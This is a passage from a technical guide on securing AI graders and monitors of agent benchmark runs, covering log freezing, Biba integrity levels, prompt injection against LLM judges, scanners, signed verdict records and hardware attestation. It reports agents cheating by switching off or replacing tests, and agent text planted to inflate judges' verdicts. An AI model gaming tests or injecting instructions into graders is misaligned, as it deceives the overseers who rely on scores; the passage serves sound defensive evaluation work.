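The strict harness also does not fix bad tests. OpenAI reviewed the same 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, and its human reviewers judged 249 (34.1%) broken, some because the tests reject correct solutions. Its automated analysis flagged 200.

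### A monitor cannot wait for the final state

A monitor has to raise an alarm before the run ends, so it can't wait for a frozen copy and reads the log as it grows. Hidden tests don't help much at this stage because a half-finished repair will fail them anyway.

The log is append-only, so it is easier to freeze in parts than the files are. A monitor can attach to each alarm the number and fingerprint of the last entry it read. A later grader can then read the same entries and judge whether the alarm was reasonable. Without the number, nobody could tell whether the monitor overlooked a command that switched off a test or had not received it yet. An agent can overwrite a file at any moment, so a monitor should inspect files from a snapshot, and the operator may have to pause the agent to take it.

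BenchShield, built by Zheng and colleagues, saves a fixed version of each event before classifying it. It checks each event against a set of rules as the event arrives, and can block a forbidden step before it affects the score. After the run, the same code can replay the saved events and produce the same verdicts on whether the rules were followed. AI auditors can add their interpretation of an event but cannot change the saved version.

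A monitor often has time to act. In 314 runs in which agents tried to cheat, the median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76%. Most of these agents did legitimate work first, so a check at the start of the run would have missed the cheating.

Zheng and colleagues tested BenchShield on 144 runs. It gave no verdict on 18 of them and was correct on 96% of the rest, but it wrongly flagged three honest runs as cheating. An AI model that read only the transcripts was correct 36% of the time. The runs with cheating were replays of recorded attacks, so the test measures how well BenchShield recognises cheating, but not whether it would stop a live agent in time.

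The full analysis costs $5–10 per run, mostly for the AI auditors. The rule-based part needs no AI model and finishes in under two minutes, so a company could apply the rules during the run and use the AI auditors afterwards. If the monitor stops a run, the company should immediately carry out the first three steps of the freezing procedure, because the files at that moment are the evidence for the alarm.

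## Reading evidence that may contain instructions to the verifier

Text in a log can mislead a grader even if the grader cannot change anything. In task 137, the agent wrote the messages, the code comments and some of the file names, and the grader reads all of them. If the grader follows an instruction in that text, or just accepts a false claim, it may pass a login page that still lets anyone in. Fingerprint checks would not catch the wrong verdict, because the log is intact.

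Databases once had a similar weakness. A customer could type a command into a form that asked for a name, and the database would run it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, credit the solution to parameterized queries, which fix the structure of a command before adding the customer's text. This works because database commands have a strict grammar. Ordinary language doesn't, so prompt injection has no equivalent cure. *AgentSecBench* (2026) expresses the difficulty as

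z = concat(I, O),

where I is the trusted instructions, O is the untrusted text and z is what the model reads. A line that tells the grader where the evidence begins is just more text in z.

### What reading does to the reader

MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written by Kenneth Biba for the US Air Force, provides a way to reason about this problem. It gives every program and file a trust level, called an integrity level. It distinguishes direct sabotage, which changes a protected file, from indirect sabotage, which gives a trusted program bad data or code so that the program does the damage. Read-only access prevents a grader from directly sabotaging the log, but it doesn't protect the grader from indirect sabotage.

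Under Biba's low-water-mark policy, a program that reads a file drops to that file's level if the file is less trusted:

t′(s) = min(t(s), t(o)),

where s is the program, o is the file, t is the trust level before reading and t′ is the level afterwards. The program may then change only files at or below its new level.

Suppose the company puts its instructions and the verdict store at level 3, the output of its own tests at level 2 and the agent's text at level 1. The grader starts at level 3. Reading the log of task 137 lowers it to level 1, so it may no longer write to the verdict store. Passing the verdict through a helper program doesn't get around this, because Biba proved that under these rules information never reaches a file more trusted than its source, however many programs handle it on the way.

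Biba also described two other policies, and neither gives the company everything it wants.

| Policy | When the grader opens the log | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | The system refuses | No verdict, because the grader has seen no evidence |
| Low-water mark | The grader reads it and drops to level 1 | The grader cannot save a trusted verdict |
| Ring | The grader reads it and stays at level 3 | The grader can save a verdict, but has to check for itself that the log has not misled it |

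Most AI graders in effect follow the ring policy and make a language model responsible for the checking. The alternative is to treat the grader's answer as level 1 until something more trusted supports it, such as a test result, a fixed rule or a person. Narisetty and colleagues call this endorsement and consider it the only legitimate way to raise the answer's level.

Under the low-water-mark policy, a program can lock itself out of files it needs, and according to MITRE the only fix is to restart it. A grader is easy to restart, and the policy is a good reason to start a new one for each log. If one grader read all 500 logs in a single conversation, text from task 137 could affect its verdict on task 138.

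### How far an agent's words move the verdict

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured the effect on 800 recorded runs of agents that use websites. The researchers rewrote the agent's reasoning in each run but left its actions and the screenshots unchanged. Nine AI models then judged whether the agent had succeeded. None of the five kinds of rewriting gave the judge an instruction. Some changed only the tone, while others added false claims, such as claims of progress the agent had not made.

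With a more confident tone, the share of failed runs that the judges passed rose by 5 to 10 percentage points. Invented progress had the largest effect. The researchers also tried a prompt warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning.

| Judge | Rise caused by invented progress | Rise after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 points | 3 points |
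| GPT-4o | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 36 points | 32 points |

If 100 of the company's 500 runs had failed, a 27-point rise would turn 27 failures into passes and add 5.4 points to the final score. The warning takes almost no effort to add, but the more robust judges often recognised fewer of the real successes. Accuracy on the original runs also predicted robustness poorly, because judges with similar accuracy differed widely in how much the rewriting changed their verdicts. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

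Direct instructions can have large effects too. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted an instruction addressed to the LLM grader into school essays. Grades rose by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, and every essay gained at least 2. The grader's prompt had no protection against such instructions, so this result is closer to a worst case than to what a careful company should expect.

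Students would not need to know much to try prompt injection on an AI grader. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Automatic Grading Systems*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) tested five AI graders on 30 questions, with 100 real student answers to each. They added the same text to answers across questions and assumed that the student knew neither the marking scheme nor which model did the grading. Even simple injections raised scores, including when the graders had existing defences.

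Developers also train models to resist planted instructions. For Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, Narisetty and colleagues cite attacker success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. Those attackers could adapt after each failure, which an agent under test usually can't, but a low success rate per attempt can still lead to a high overall rate when there are many attempts.

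*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) separates two ways untrusted text can do harm. The model may treat the text as a command, or it may correctly treat it as evidence but give it too much weight. The essay tests covered the first problem, and *Gaming the Judge* tested the second. Most available defences address the first.

### Limiting what a misled grader can do

A company can start by removing the grader's tools, so that an instruction in the evidence can corrupt at most one verdict. The read handle and verdict channel described earlier come close to this. Without tools, however, the grader cannot run the code or look for evidence missing from the log. The company can partly make up for this by running the tests first and giving the grader the results.

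A fixed output format protects whatever reads the verdict. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports, which anyone can write. The agent never reads the reports. A small program gives each report to a fresh model that has no network connection or access to the project's files, asks one question, and accepts only one of three answers. Each call can therefore pass at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits from the report to the agent, as long as timing and failures reveal nothing more.

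A grader that may answer only "pass" or "fail" outputs a single bit, but that is the bit the agent would want to control, so the format does not make the verdict more accurate. It also leaves no room for the reasons people need to check the verdict. The company could have the grader return the numbers of the log entries it relied on and let a script fetch those entries. The next program should treat any explanation the grader writes as untrusted. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same rule to any free text passed between components, and lets untrusted text serve as evidence but never fill in a field that grants approval.

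### Separating reading from deciding

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a two-model arrangement proposed by the programmer Simon Willison. The first model has tools but never sees untrusted text. A second model without tools reads that text, and the first handles its answers only by label, without being able to read them.

For grading, one or more AI readers could answer narrow questions about the log, and a fixed rule could turn the answers into a verdict. In task 137, the questions might be whether the agent changed a test and whether the repaired page rejects an empty password. A test in the fresh environment can answer the second question without an AI reader. This arrangement is less useful for open-ended work, where nobody can list all the relevant questions in advance. Even with narrow questions, a misled reader can answer wrongly.

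Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) also tracks where each piece of data came from. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan, labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks the labels before each tool call.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the material agents read, compared with 84% for an agent without CaMeL. According to Narisetty and colleagues, no attack of the kind CaMeL guards against succeeded. However, CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, and a company would have to rewrite its agent to use it. CaMeL's developers showed that information can still leak indirectly, for example through which branch of the plan the agent follows.

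CaMeL controls actions, and the only action a grader without tools takes is to give its verdict. But its labels would still be useful. The company could require every pass to rest on at least one value that the agent did not write. The agent's statement that all tests pass would then not be enough without other evidence, such as the login test in the fresh environment. Biba proposed a similar label for audits, which records the least trusted information that could have influenced each file. The label doesn't block anything, but it would let a reviewer find every pass that depends only on the agent's word.

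Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have mostly tested such systems against fixed sets of attacks. Most of twelve earlier defences failed more than 90% of the time once attackers adapted to them, although many had looked nearly perfect in fixed tests. Narisetty and colleagues therefore designed an attack against Progent, a system that checks each tool call against fixed rules. Their attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, while ordinary attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time with Progent and 25.8% without it. This is encouraging, but they used one small model and a single attack template.

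### Checks before the model reads

Some facts about a log, such as how many messages it contains, do not depend on interpretation. AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models working on 71 hacking tasks. About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long. Nearly all the model's messages in them were refusals, and it entered most of these with the tool for submitting answers. Counting messages was enough to lead the researchers to the problem, and the wording of a log does not affect a script that only counts its messages.

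Filters that look for planted instructions are less dependable. If the filter is a language model, the text it reads can mislead it too. A list of suspicious phrases misses reworded instructions, just as a search for leaked answers misses reworded answers. These filters are still useful for choosing which logs people should examine.

The company could also remove the agent's commentary from the grader's copy. This would have prevented the effect in *Gaming the Judge*, but it removes evidence, because an agent sometimes explains openly that it is about to cheat. Another option is to rewrite the commentary. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) proposes reducing untrusted text to plain factual statements without commands. However, whatever rewrites the text is still exposed to the commands, and rewriting doesn't correct false claims. One compromise is to run two graders, one with the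 commentary and one without, and send the log to a person if they disagree.

Using several different models as judges helps if they make different mistakes. If planted text misleads each of three judges 10% of the time, independently of the others, it misleads a majority 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If all three are misled in the same cases, the figure stays at 10% and the company has paid three times as much with no benefit. The real figure is probably in between, since invented progress raised errors across models from several developers.

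### How CAISI and AISI organise AI reading of logs

CAISI used three reviewer models to look for cheating in its stored logs. Each received the full transcript, a rubric and background on the task. The rubric listed the known kinds of cheating for that benchmark, with examples of what did and did not count, plus an "other" category for unexpected kinds. For each finding, the reviewers gave a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers, all in a fixed format. CAISI averaged the scores and reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

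The first versions deliberately flagged too much, for example every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the intended one. People then read the flagged cases, tightened the rubric and kept their labels for testing later versions. Disagreements between the models were a sign of unclear rules. CAISI also found that the reviewers struggled to tell from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, and that they mistook some intended solutions for shortcuts. Supplying the original score and the official solution made them more reliable.

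That background creates risks when the log may contain text meant to manipulate the reviewer. A reviewer that knows the original score may be biased towards it, and a misled reviewer could copy the official solution into its justification, where a later agent might find it. CAISI was looking for cheating by agents and did not set out to test whether its reviewers could be manipulated through the transcripts.

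Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), from AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, turn this kind of practice into a procedure in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. Their examples use Inspect Scout, an open-source library for reading logs, and they call any automatic reader a scanner.

1. Decide what the analysis is for.
2. Collect the logs in a database and remove incomplete runs.
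3. Read some logs by hand, then explore the rest with searches and models.
4. Turn the general question into one with observable signals.
5. Build the scanner and refine it on small batches.
6. Validate it against human labels.
7. Use the results.

A company looking for tampering should change step 2 and keep the incomplete runs, since a crash may be the agent's doing.

In the guide's main example, the researchers wanted to know how often models had refused to attempt hacking puzzles. A keyword search missed refusals in unexpected wording, so they built a scanner from a language model. Early versions sometimes continued the puzzle instead of grading the attempt, because the scanner followed the task in the transcript even though nobody had planted an instruction there. The researchers recommend stating clearly that the scanner's job is to grade, and marking where the transcript begins and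 ends.

They also recommend asking the scanner to explain its reasoning before giving a score and to quote the supporting passages, because scanners sometimes report things that are not in the log. A script can then check that each quoted passage appears in the log. This catches passages the scanner invented, but not false statements the agent actually made.

### Checking the reader against people

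To validate a scanner, Dubois and colleagues advise sampling from every category of result, including logs in which the scanner found nothing. If people check only the flagged logs, they can't find what the scanner missed. The people who label the sample should ideally not know the scanner's results. On the refusal task, the scanner sorted logs into four categories with 99.0% accuracy. That figure is probably flattering, because refusals are usually easy to recognise and the researcher who built the scanner also supplied the labels. The guide is inconsistent about whether the scanner was GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.

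A high detection rate can be meaningless without a comparison. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with four types of fault. But those faults left the reply unchanged, so the judge had received exactly the same text as for the correct runs, and it flagged those equally often. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting

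D = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged,

which was zero for this judge. When told to check every step, the same model flagged all the faults of these types and none of 100 correct runs.

Even with that result, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% at the usual 95% confidence level. The same arithmetic applies to human review. If the company's grader passes 400 logs and people check 100 of them at random without finding a mistake, about 14 of the 400 could still be wrong. Checking more logs takes more time, and human readers also make mistakes, as the panels in *Hearsay* showed. The company can make better use of its reviewers by adding logs on which the judges disagreed, or on which the only evidence for a pass is the agent's own claim. It should still keep the random sample, because only that gives an unbiased error rate.

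These error rates also go out of date. Dubois and colleagues advise validating a scanner again whenever the model behind it changes, and a change in the agent under test can matter just as much. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI has tracked the properties that make this possible in its pre-release tests of frontier models. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A grader that the company validated on one agent may therefore miss more in the next agent's logs, so the company should label a fresh sample for each new agent before relying on the grader's scores.

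## Recording verdicts and corrections outside the evidence

Even a well-validated grader will sometimes give a wrong verdict that somebody has to correct later, as Anthropic did with its BrowseComp scores. If verdicts are stored inside the logs, every correction also changes the evidence. For example, Inspect, AISI's evaluation toolkit, keeps scores in the log file.

### How Inspect changes a score

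Rescoring an old log leaves the original file unchanged unless the user chooses to overwrite it. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes how a user can also edit a single score by hand, supplying a new value and, optionally, a name and a reason. Inspect keeps the old value in a history attached to the score, adds the edit to the log's list of events and recalculates the overall result. Nothing changes on disk until the user saves the log. Saving replaces the original file unless the user names another location.

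The history works well for honest corrections but offers little protection against dishonest ones, because it is in the same file as the score and anyone who can change the score can also rewrite the history. Users can also enter any text as the name. As UK AISI warns about logs from other people, "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it".

If the company fingerprinted the log file of task 137 when the run ended, even an honest edit means the file no longer matches its fingerprint. The mismatch looks the same whether somebody corrected the score or rewrote the transcript.

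Rescoring carries a different risk, because the log can influence which scorer and model are used to judge it. Inspect's rescoring command runs code named by the log and uses the model settings recorded there, so UK AISI's *inspect score* advises running it only on trusted logs. Two releases in October 2026 reduced the risk. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), editing a log no longer imports files that the log names, and rescoring no longer imports a file that the log names as a scorer. Users who specify their own scorer also avoid loading the log's task file, but Inspect still takes the model from the log unless they override it. The company should therefore take the scorer, model and settings from its own files.

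### Tools that keep results elsewhere

By contrast, UK AISI's *Scanners* explains that Inspect's scanners write their findings to a separate folder rather than to the log, unless the user runs a scanner as a scorer. That folder is inside the log folder by default, so the company should choose another location if it wants to deny the scanner all write access to the log folder. Weights & Biases' *Rescore Evaluation* describes a similar separation in its evaluation tool, Weave, where a command creates a new evaluation run and preserves the identifiers of the original predictions.

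Storing findings in a separate folder protects the log from the grader, but each finding must still point to the right log. Meridian Labs' *Results* lists what the scanning library stores with each finding, including the path to the log, the scanner's source file and settings, the value, an explanation and the messages the scanner cited. The list includes neither a fingerprint of the log nor a signature. If somebody replaced the log of task 137 with an altered file at the same path, the old finding would point to the replacement.

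SLSA, a framework for checking how organisations build software, already defines a format for recording verdicts as signed summaries. Each summary must include the verifier, the time and the result, and can include fingerprints of the software, the policy and the evidence behind the decision. A later version of the format adds the verifier's version number. An AI grader's verdict must also identify the prompt and the passages that the grader relied on.

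### What a verdict entry contains

In the company's design, a small routine saves the verdict the grader submits. The grader should supply only the fields that require judgment, because a misled grader could otherwise name the wrong log or claim to be another model.

| Field | Contents | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Run number, and fingerprints of the log and the agent's final files | Launcher |
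| Verifier | Exact model version, fingerprints of the prompt and grading code, settings and random seed | Launcher |
| Verdict | Pass, fail or undecidable | Grader |
| Passages | Numbers of the log entries that support or contradict the verdict | Grader |
| Reasons | A short explanation, which later programs treat as untrusted | Grader |
| Corrects | Number and fingerprint of an earlier verdict, if any | Launcher |
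| Time | When the routine saved the entry | Saving routine |
| Signature | Covers every other field | Saving routine |

The prompt matters as much as the model. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) counts each combination of a model and a prompt as a separate judge. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) compares three prompts for judging mathematical proofs. One prompt led the judge to accept most correct proofs but also many wrong ones, while another led it to accept few wrong proofs but reject many correct ones. If the company stored only the model's name, nobody could tell whether two conflicting verdicts came from the same judge.

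A model's public name may cover several versions. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of AI judges, recorded the exact model version, fingerprints of the prompt and source code, the request settings and the provider for every run.

The table below shows a hypothetical verdict on task 137 and a later correction. The log's fingerprints are the four-character values from the hash-chain example, in which the agent switched off a test in entry 2.

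| Field | Verdict 137 | Verdict 501 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Log 51b8, final files a3e6 | Log 51b8, final files a3e6, login test output 90d4 |
| Verifier | Model A, version 4.1; prompt 2f1d; code 6e07; seed 8812 | Model B, version 2.0; prompt 77c0; code 6e07; seed 3305 |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |
| Passages | Entries 3 and 4 | Entries 2 and 4 |
| Reasons | The agent changed the login code and reported success | The agent switched off the failing test, and the page still accepts an empty password |
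| Corrects | None | Verdict 137, fingerprint 5e0c |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:06 UTC | 17 November 2026, 09:30 UTC |
| Signature | Saving routine, key 1 | Saving routine, key 1 |

Verdict 137 stays in the store after verdict 501 corrects it from a pass to a fail. If 400 of the 500 runs had passed before the correction, the company's score would be 80.0% counting verdicts 1 to 500 and 79.8% counting verdicts 1 to 501. A published score should therefore come with the number of the last verdict it includes, so that anyone with access to the store can recalculate it.

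The company also needs a rule for which verdict counts. It could count the latest correction and mark the run as disputed if two corrections of the same verdict disagree. If the company keeps the verdicts in append-only storage and records their fingerprints with an outside party, it cannot quietly remove a correction it dislikes.

### The rule for auditors' working papers

Financial auditors have worked under a similar rule for two decades. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the US. Its standard on audit documentation covers the working papers in which auditors record their work, evidence and conclusions.

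Under PCAOB's *AS 1215*, auditors must assemble a final set of papers within 14 days of releasing their report. The papers "must not be deleted or discarded" after that date. Auditors may still add to them, but each addition must show the date, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason. They must keep the papers for seven years. The previous limit for assembling the papers was 45 days, according to the Federal Register (2024), and the 14-day limit applied to the largest firms first. Amendments to two other paragraphs take effect on 15 December 2026 and do not change the rule on additions.

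The correction to task 137 meets the same conditions because it has a date, a named verifier and a reason. The standard also requires auditors to keep information that contradicts their conclusions, so the grader has to list passages for and against its verdict. If the first grader had done this, verdict 137 would have included entry 2, or the omission would have shown that the grader overlooked it.

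Auditors sometimes discover later that their working papers don't show whether they did a piece of work. Under the wording in force until 15 December, they need persuasive evidence that they did it, and an oral explanation alone is not enough. The same rule is sensible for AI graders. If the company asks a model weeks later why it passed task 137, the model produces a new explanation, which is poor evidence of what led to the original verdict.

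A grader doesn't need the 14-day window that the standard gives people to put their papers in order, because a program can save its verdict at once. The window would only give the company a chance to discard verdicts it didn't like.

### Checking which verifier ran

The company writes the "verifier" field, so an outsider may want proof that the named model did the grading. The company could instead use a smaller model to save money, or choose a more lenient one.

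Signatures are the easiest check but prove the least. A valid signature shows that the holder of a key vouched for the entry. If the company holds the key, it could sign a false model name. A signature from the model's provider, covering the request and the reply, would be stronger evidence. Under SLSA, users should also accept only particular pairs of signer and verifier, so that nobody can use a genuine key to sign for an unrelated verifier.

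**Rerunning the grader** requires no trust in the company's key, but AI models often give different answers to the same input because small rounding differences change which token they choose. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs on the same input produced 80 different outputs, even though the model was set to choose the most likely token every time. *EigenAI*'s developers control the hardware and software tightly enough to make every run identical. *EigenAI* (2026) explains that a simple comparison could not settle a dispute if runs differed.

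Karvonen and colleagues' method tolerates small differences. A model gives every possible next token a score, the software adds random noise generated from a seed, and the token with the highest total becomes the output. The checker repeats the calculation with a trusted copy of the model and the same seed, then computes

δ = z(t̂) − z(t*),

where z is a token's total, t̂ is the token that the checker's copy would have chosen and t* is the token in the stored output. If the two are the same, δ is zero. Rounding causes occasional small gaps, while a different model causes more and larger ones. In their tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could identify a substitute model stored at lower precision almost perfectly from 300 tokens.

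A bare "pass" has far fewer than 300 tokens, so the company would have to keep the grader's full explanations, or the outsider would have to combine many verdicts. The outsider also needs a copy of the model, which rules out most commercial models. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) notes that a match from rerunning can show that an output is consistent with the claimed process, but not which execution produced it.

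**Hardware attestation** can show which software was running when it produced the verdict. The grader runs in an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory stays encrypted, so that the computer's operator cannot read it or change it. The processor contains a secret key from its manufacturer. It fingerprints each layer of software as it loads and signs the list. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how an outsider checks the result:

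1. Confirm that the signature leads back to the manufacturer.
2. Confirm that the report contains a random number the outsider supplied, which rules out an old report.
3. Build the same software from its public source code and compare the fingerprints.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system that runs a whole evaluation this way. The enclave loads the model, the audit code and the test data, runs the audit, and signs a statement that ties the fingerprints of all three to the result. It then publishes the statement in a transparency log. The researchers tested a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclaves could not use graphics processors (GPUs), which normally run such models.

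| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary processor cores, with enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four ordinary processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave reduced the speed by only about 10%, but it more than doubled the cost because it required a larger machine. Most of the slowdown came from the lack of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches the set-up without an enclave. Based on their prices, the set-up with the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU.

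Newer GPUs support enclaves directly. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of about 1–3% in well-configured systems and 30–40% in poorly configured ones. They did not measure start-up or attestation. Both work for a company in this field. On a system with an older Nvidia GPU, *EnclaveX* (2026) reports about 1.2 seconds per attestation, which is negligible for a grader that reads a long log.

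The method has also worked with a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which Trask and colleagues tested on private safety prompts in an enclave. The evaluators never received the model, and Google never saw the prompts. Their overhead figure of under 5% comes from a 2023 source, not from this test. The company could similarly let its auditor confirm which grading prompt it used while keeping the prompt secret from the agent's developers.

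*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) presents an attested grader for research proposals. Attestation can confirm that the approved model and scoring rules processed the submitted text, but not that the score was fair. A grader misled by the log of task 137 would produce a wrong verdict that still passed attestation. Bicakci recommends that an independent body maintain the list of approved fingerprints, since an organisation that checks itself against its own list has a conflict of interest.

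The hardware can also fail. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), manufacturers have accepted weaker protection against physical attacks in exchange for speed. This is a serious weakness if the grader runs on a machine in the company's own building, so an outside cloud provider is a better host. A mathematical proof of the computation would avoid relying on hardware but is still far too slow for this purpose. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that would take about 18 days to prove the computation behind 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model.

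Even with these checks, the company could run the correct grader ten times and save only the verdict it prefers. The launcher's list of handles can expose this, because every handle it gave a grader should have a matching verdict or a recorded failure. Deriving the random seed from the log's anchored fingerprint would also stop the company from trying different seeds.

### Who checks the verifier

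The company can use a second grader to check the first, but the second can also be wrong, and so can any grader added after it. It helps that each new grader can return to the original log and doesn't have to rely on the previous verdict. The verdicts form another record, which later verifiers may read but not change.

Suppose the agent's developers dispute verdict 501 and insist that the login page works. The company and its auditor could proceed as follows:

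1. Compare the log and the final files with their anchored fingerprints.
2. Check the signatures on both verdicts and look up the passages they cite.
3. Run the login test again on a new copy of the files.
4. Ask a person or a different model to judge the run without seeing either verdict.
5. Save the result as verdict 502, with a reference to verdict 501.

If the fingerprints don't match, neither verdict has a reliable basis, and the company has to repeat the run. If the log lacks the necessary evidence, verdict 502 should be "undecidable". Otherwise, the login test will probably settle the dispute, because both sides can see whether the page accepts an empty password.

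Disputes about open-ended work rarely have such a test, so people may have to decide them. In Bicakci's design, a human panel makes the final funding decision, and the system records that decision separately from the AI's score, along with any disagreement. AS 1215 sets a useful standard for what the panel should receive. It requires papers that let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work understand what the auditors did, found and concluded. For task 137, an engineer who has never seen the run should be able to start from verdict 501, open entry 2 and find the command that switched off the test.

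## Testing the design before relying on it

A company can follow every recommendation so far and still leave a gap, such as a forgotten password in the grader's container, so it should try to break its own design before relying on any verdict. It should also write down each pass condition before testing, because a disappointing result is easy to explain away afterwards. Dai and colleagues registered 59 predictions for their later experiments this way, and 14 did not hold as written.

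| Test | Pass condition | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| **Write attempts:** try every change with the verifier's own credentials | Storage refuses all of them, and reading still works | The verifier, or text that misleads it, can alter the evidence |
| **Fingerprint comparison:** fingerprint the evidence before and after the verifier runs | Nothing has changed | Something in the grading process writes to the evidence, and these changes could hide a real edit |
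| **Planted alterations:** remove, change or add entries in copies of logs | The checks flag the altered copies and no others | Tampering of that kind can go unnoticed |
| **Idle agent:** run an agent that does nothing | It scores zero | Part of the score does not come from the agent's work |
| **Broken logging:** cut the logging path during a run | The run stops, or the harness marks it incomplete | A gap in the log looks like a period when nothing happened |

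### Trying to change the evidence

For the write attempts, the tester takes the grader's place in its container, with exactly the account, handles and settings that the launcher provides. They then try to overwrite a log, add an entry, upload another version under the same name, delete the log, change its retention date, remove a legal hold and change the file's permissions. The log should be disposable, with a short retention period, because an attempt may succeed.

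A refusal proves little if the command would have failed anyway, for example because of a misspelled file name. The tester should therefore confirm that each command works for an account that has permission. Dai and colleagues did this for their network restrictions by checking that a direct request to the model provider failed and that the same request through the proxy succeeded.

A blocked network can also hide a fault in the permissions. Without a connection, every attempt to change cloud storage fails, even if the container holds a key that could delete everything. The tester should search the container for keys and passwords and try them from a computer with network access. In Dai and colleagues' first set-up, the five harnesses inherited the login for the ledger's database and could have added entries in the second writer's name, although none did. The researchers then created separate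 accounts, tried to add an entry under the wrong one, and confirmed that the database refused it.

Read access and write access need separate tests. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describe SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark that kept its tests in a password-protected archive. An agent without the password could still list the files and replace the tests with ones that always pass.

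The write attempts cover only changes that the tester thought of. Running the real grader may reveal others, such as a disk that changes when a computer mounts it. The company should fingerprint the logs, the agent's final files and the scoring code, grade all 500 runs, then fingerprint everything again and compare. It should also compare permissions, retention dates and the list of file versions, because a file's fingerprint covers only its contents. A hash chain can also leave out fields. Dai and colleagues' chain covered each entry's text and number but not its time, so it would not have exposed a changed time. Altering one field at a time in a copy of the log would reveal any field the chain leaves out.

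A model that behaves well during the test may behave differently after reading a misleading log. The company should therefore replace the model with a script that misuses every tool the model has, then repeat the comparison.

### Eleven questions from the Agent-Eval Checklist

Wang and colleagues, who built BenchJack, also wrote the Agent-Eval Checklist, which has 30 questions for people who design benchmarks. Eleven of them concern isolation and permissions:

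- Does the scoring code run outside the agent's container?
- Are the answers and scoring criteria missing from the agent's file system?
- Are the tests and scoring scripts read-only?
- Does the evaluator copy the agent's work out before inspecting it?
- Does the evaluator check that the scoring scripts are intact before running them?
- If the agent and scorer have to share an environment, does the operating system limit what each can read and write?
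- Does the agent have only the rights its task requires, without full administrator rights?
- Is the agent's environment free of channels that control the host computer?
- Can the agent reach only the internet addresses it needs?
- Are the host's folders read-only, apart from one working folder?
- Has somebody reviewed the permissions for each task separately?

The last five questions are about the agent, but the company should ask them about the grader too. In AgentBench, the container for database tasks had full administrator rights and a connection to the program that controls the host's containers, neither of which the tasks needed. An agent that could run code in that container could have taken over the host.

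The checklist does not cover retention dates, anchors or missing log entries, so it can't replace the tests. The company also has to check that stricter isolation hasn't changed how the agent works. When Dai and colleagues first isolated a harness, it could no longer download its list of model limits and fell back to a much lower output limit. Seven of the 28 runs ended after one call to the model, and the researchers had to repeat the whole test.

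### Planting alterations

The tester makes one change to each copy and mixes the changed copies with unchanged ones. Fingerprints should catch every simple edit. The tester also recomputes the hash chain to imitate a harness that wrote something false in the first place. Only a comparison with the second writer's record can then reveal the change. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes a similar but untried test in which the tester deletes entries and re-signs the shortened log.

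Carelessly planted alterations make the test too easy. With Dai and colleagues' first set, a model that saw the original and altered copies side by side picked the altered one 84% of the time. Added entries had kept the identifiers and times of the entries they were copied from, and token counts still included deleted messages.

The altered copies can also test the grader's judgment. If the missing entry would have decided the case, the correct verdict is "undecidable". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends counting false reports of a violation separately and treating a lost log as a fault regardless of the verdict.

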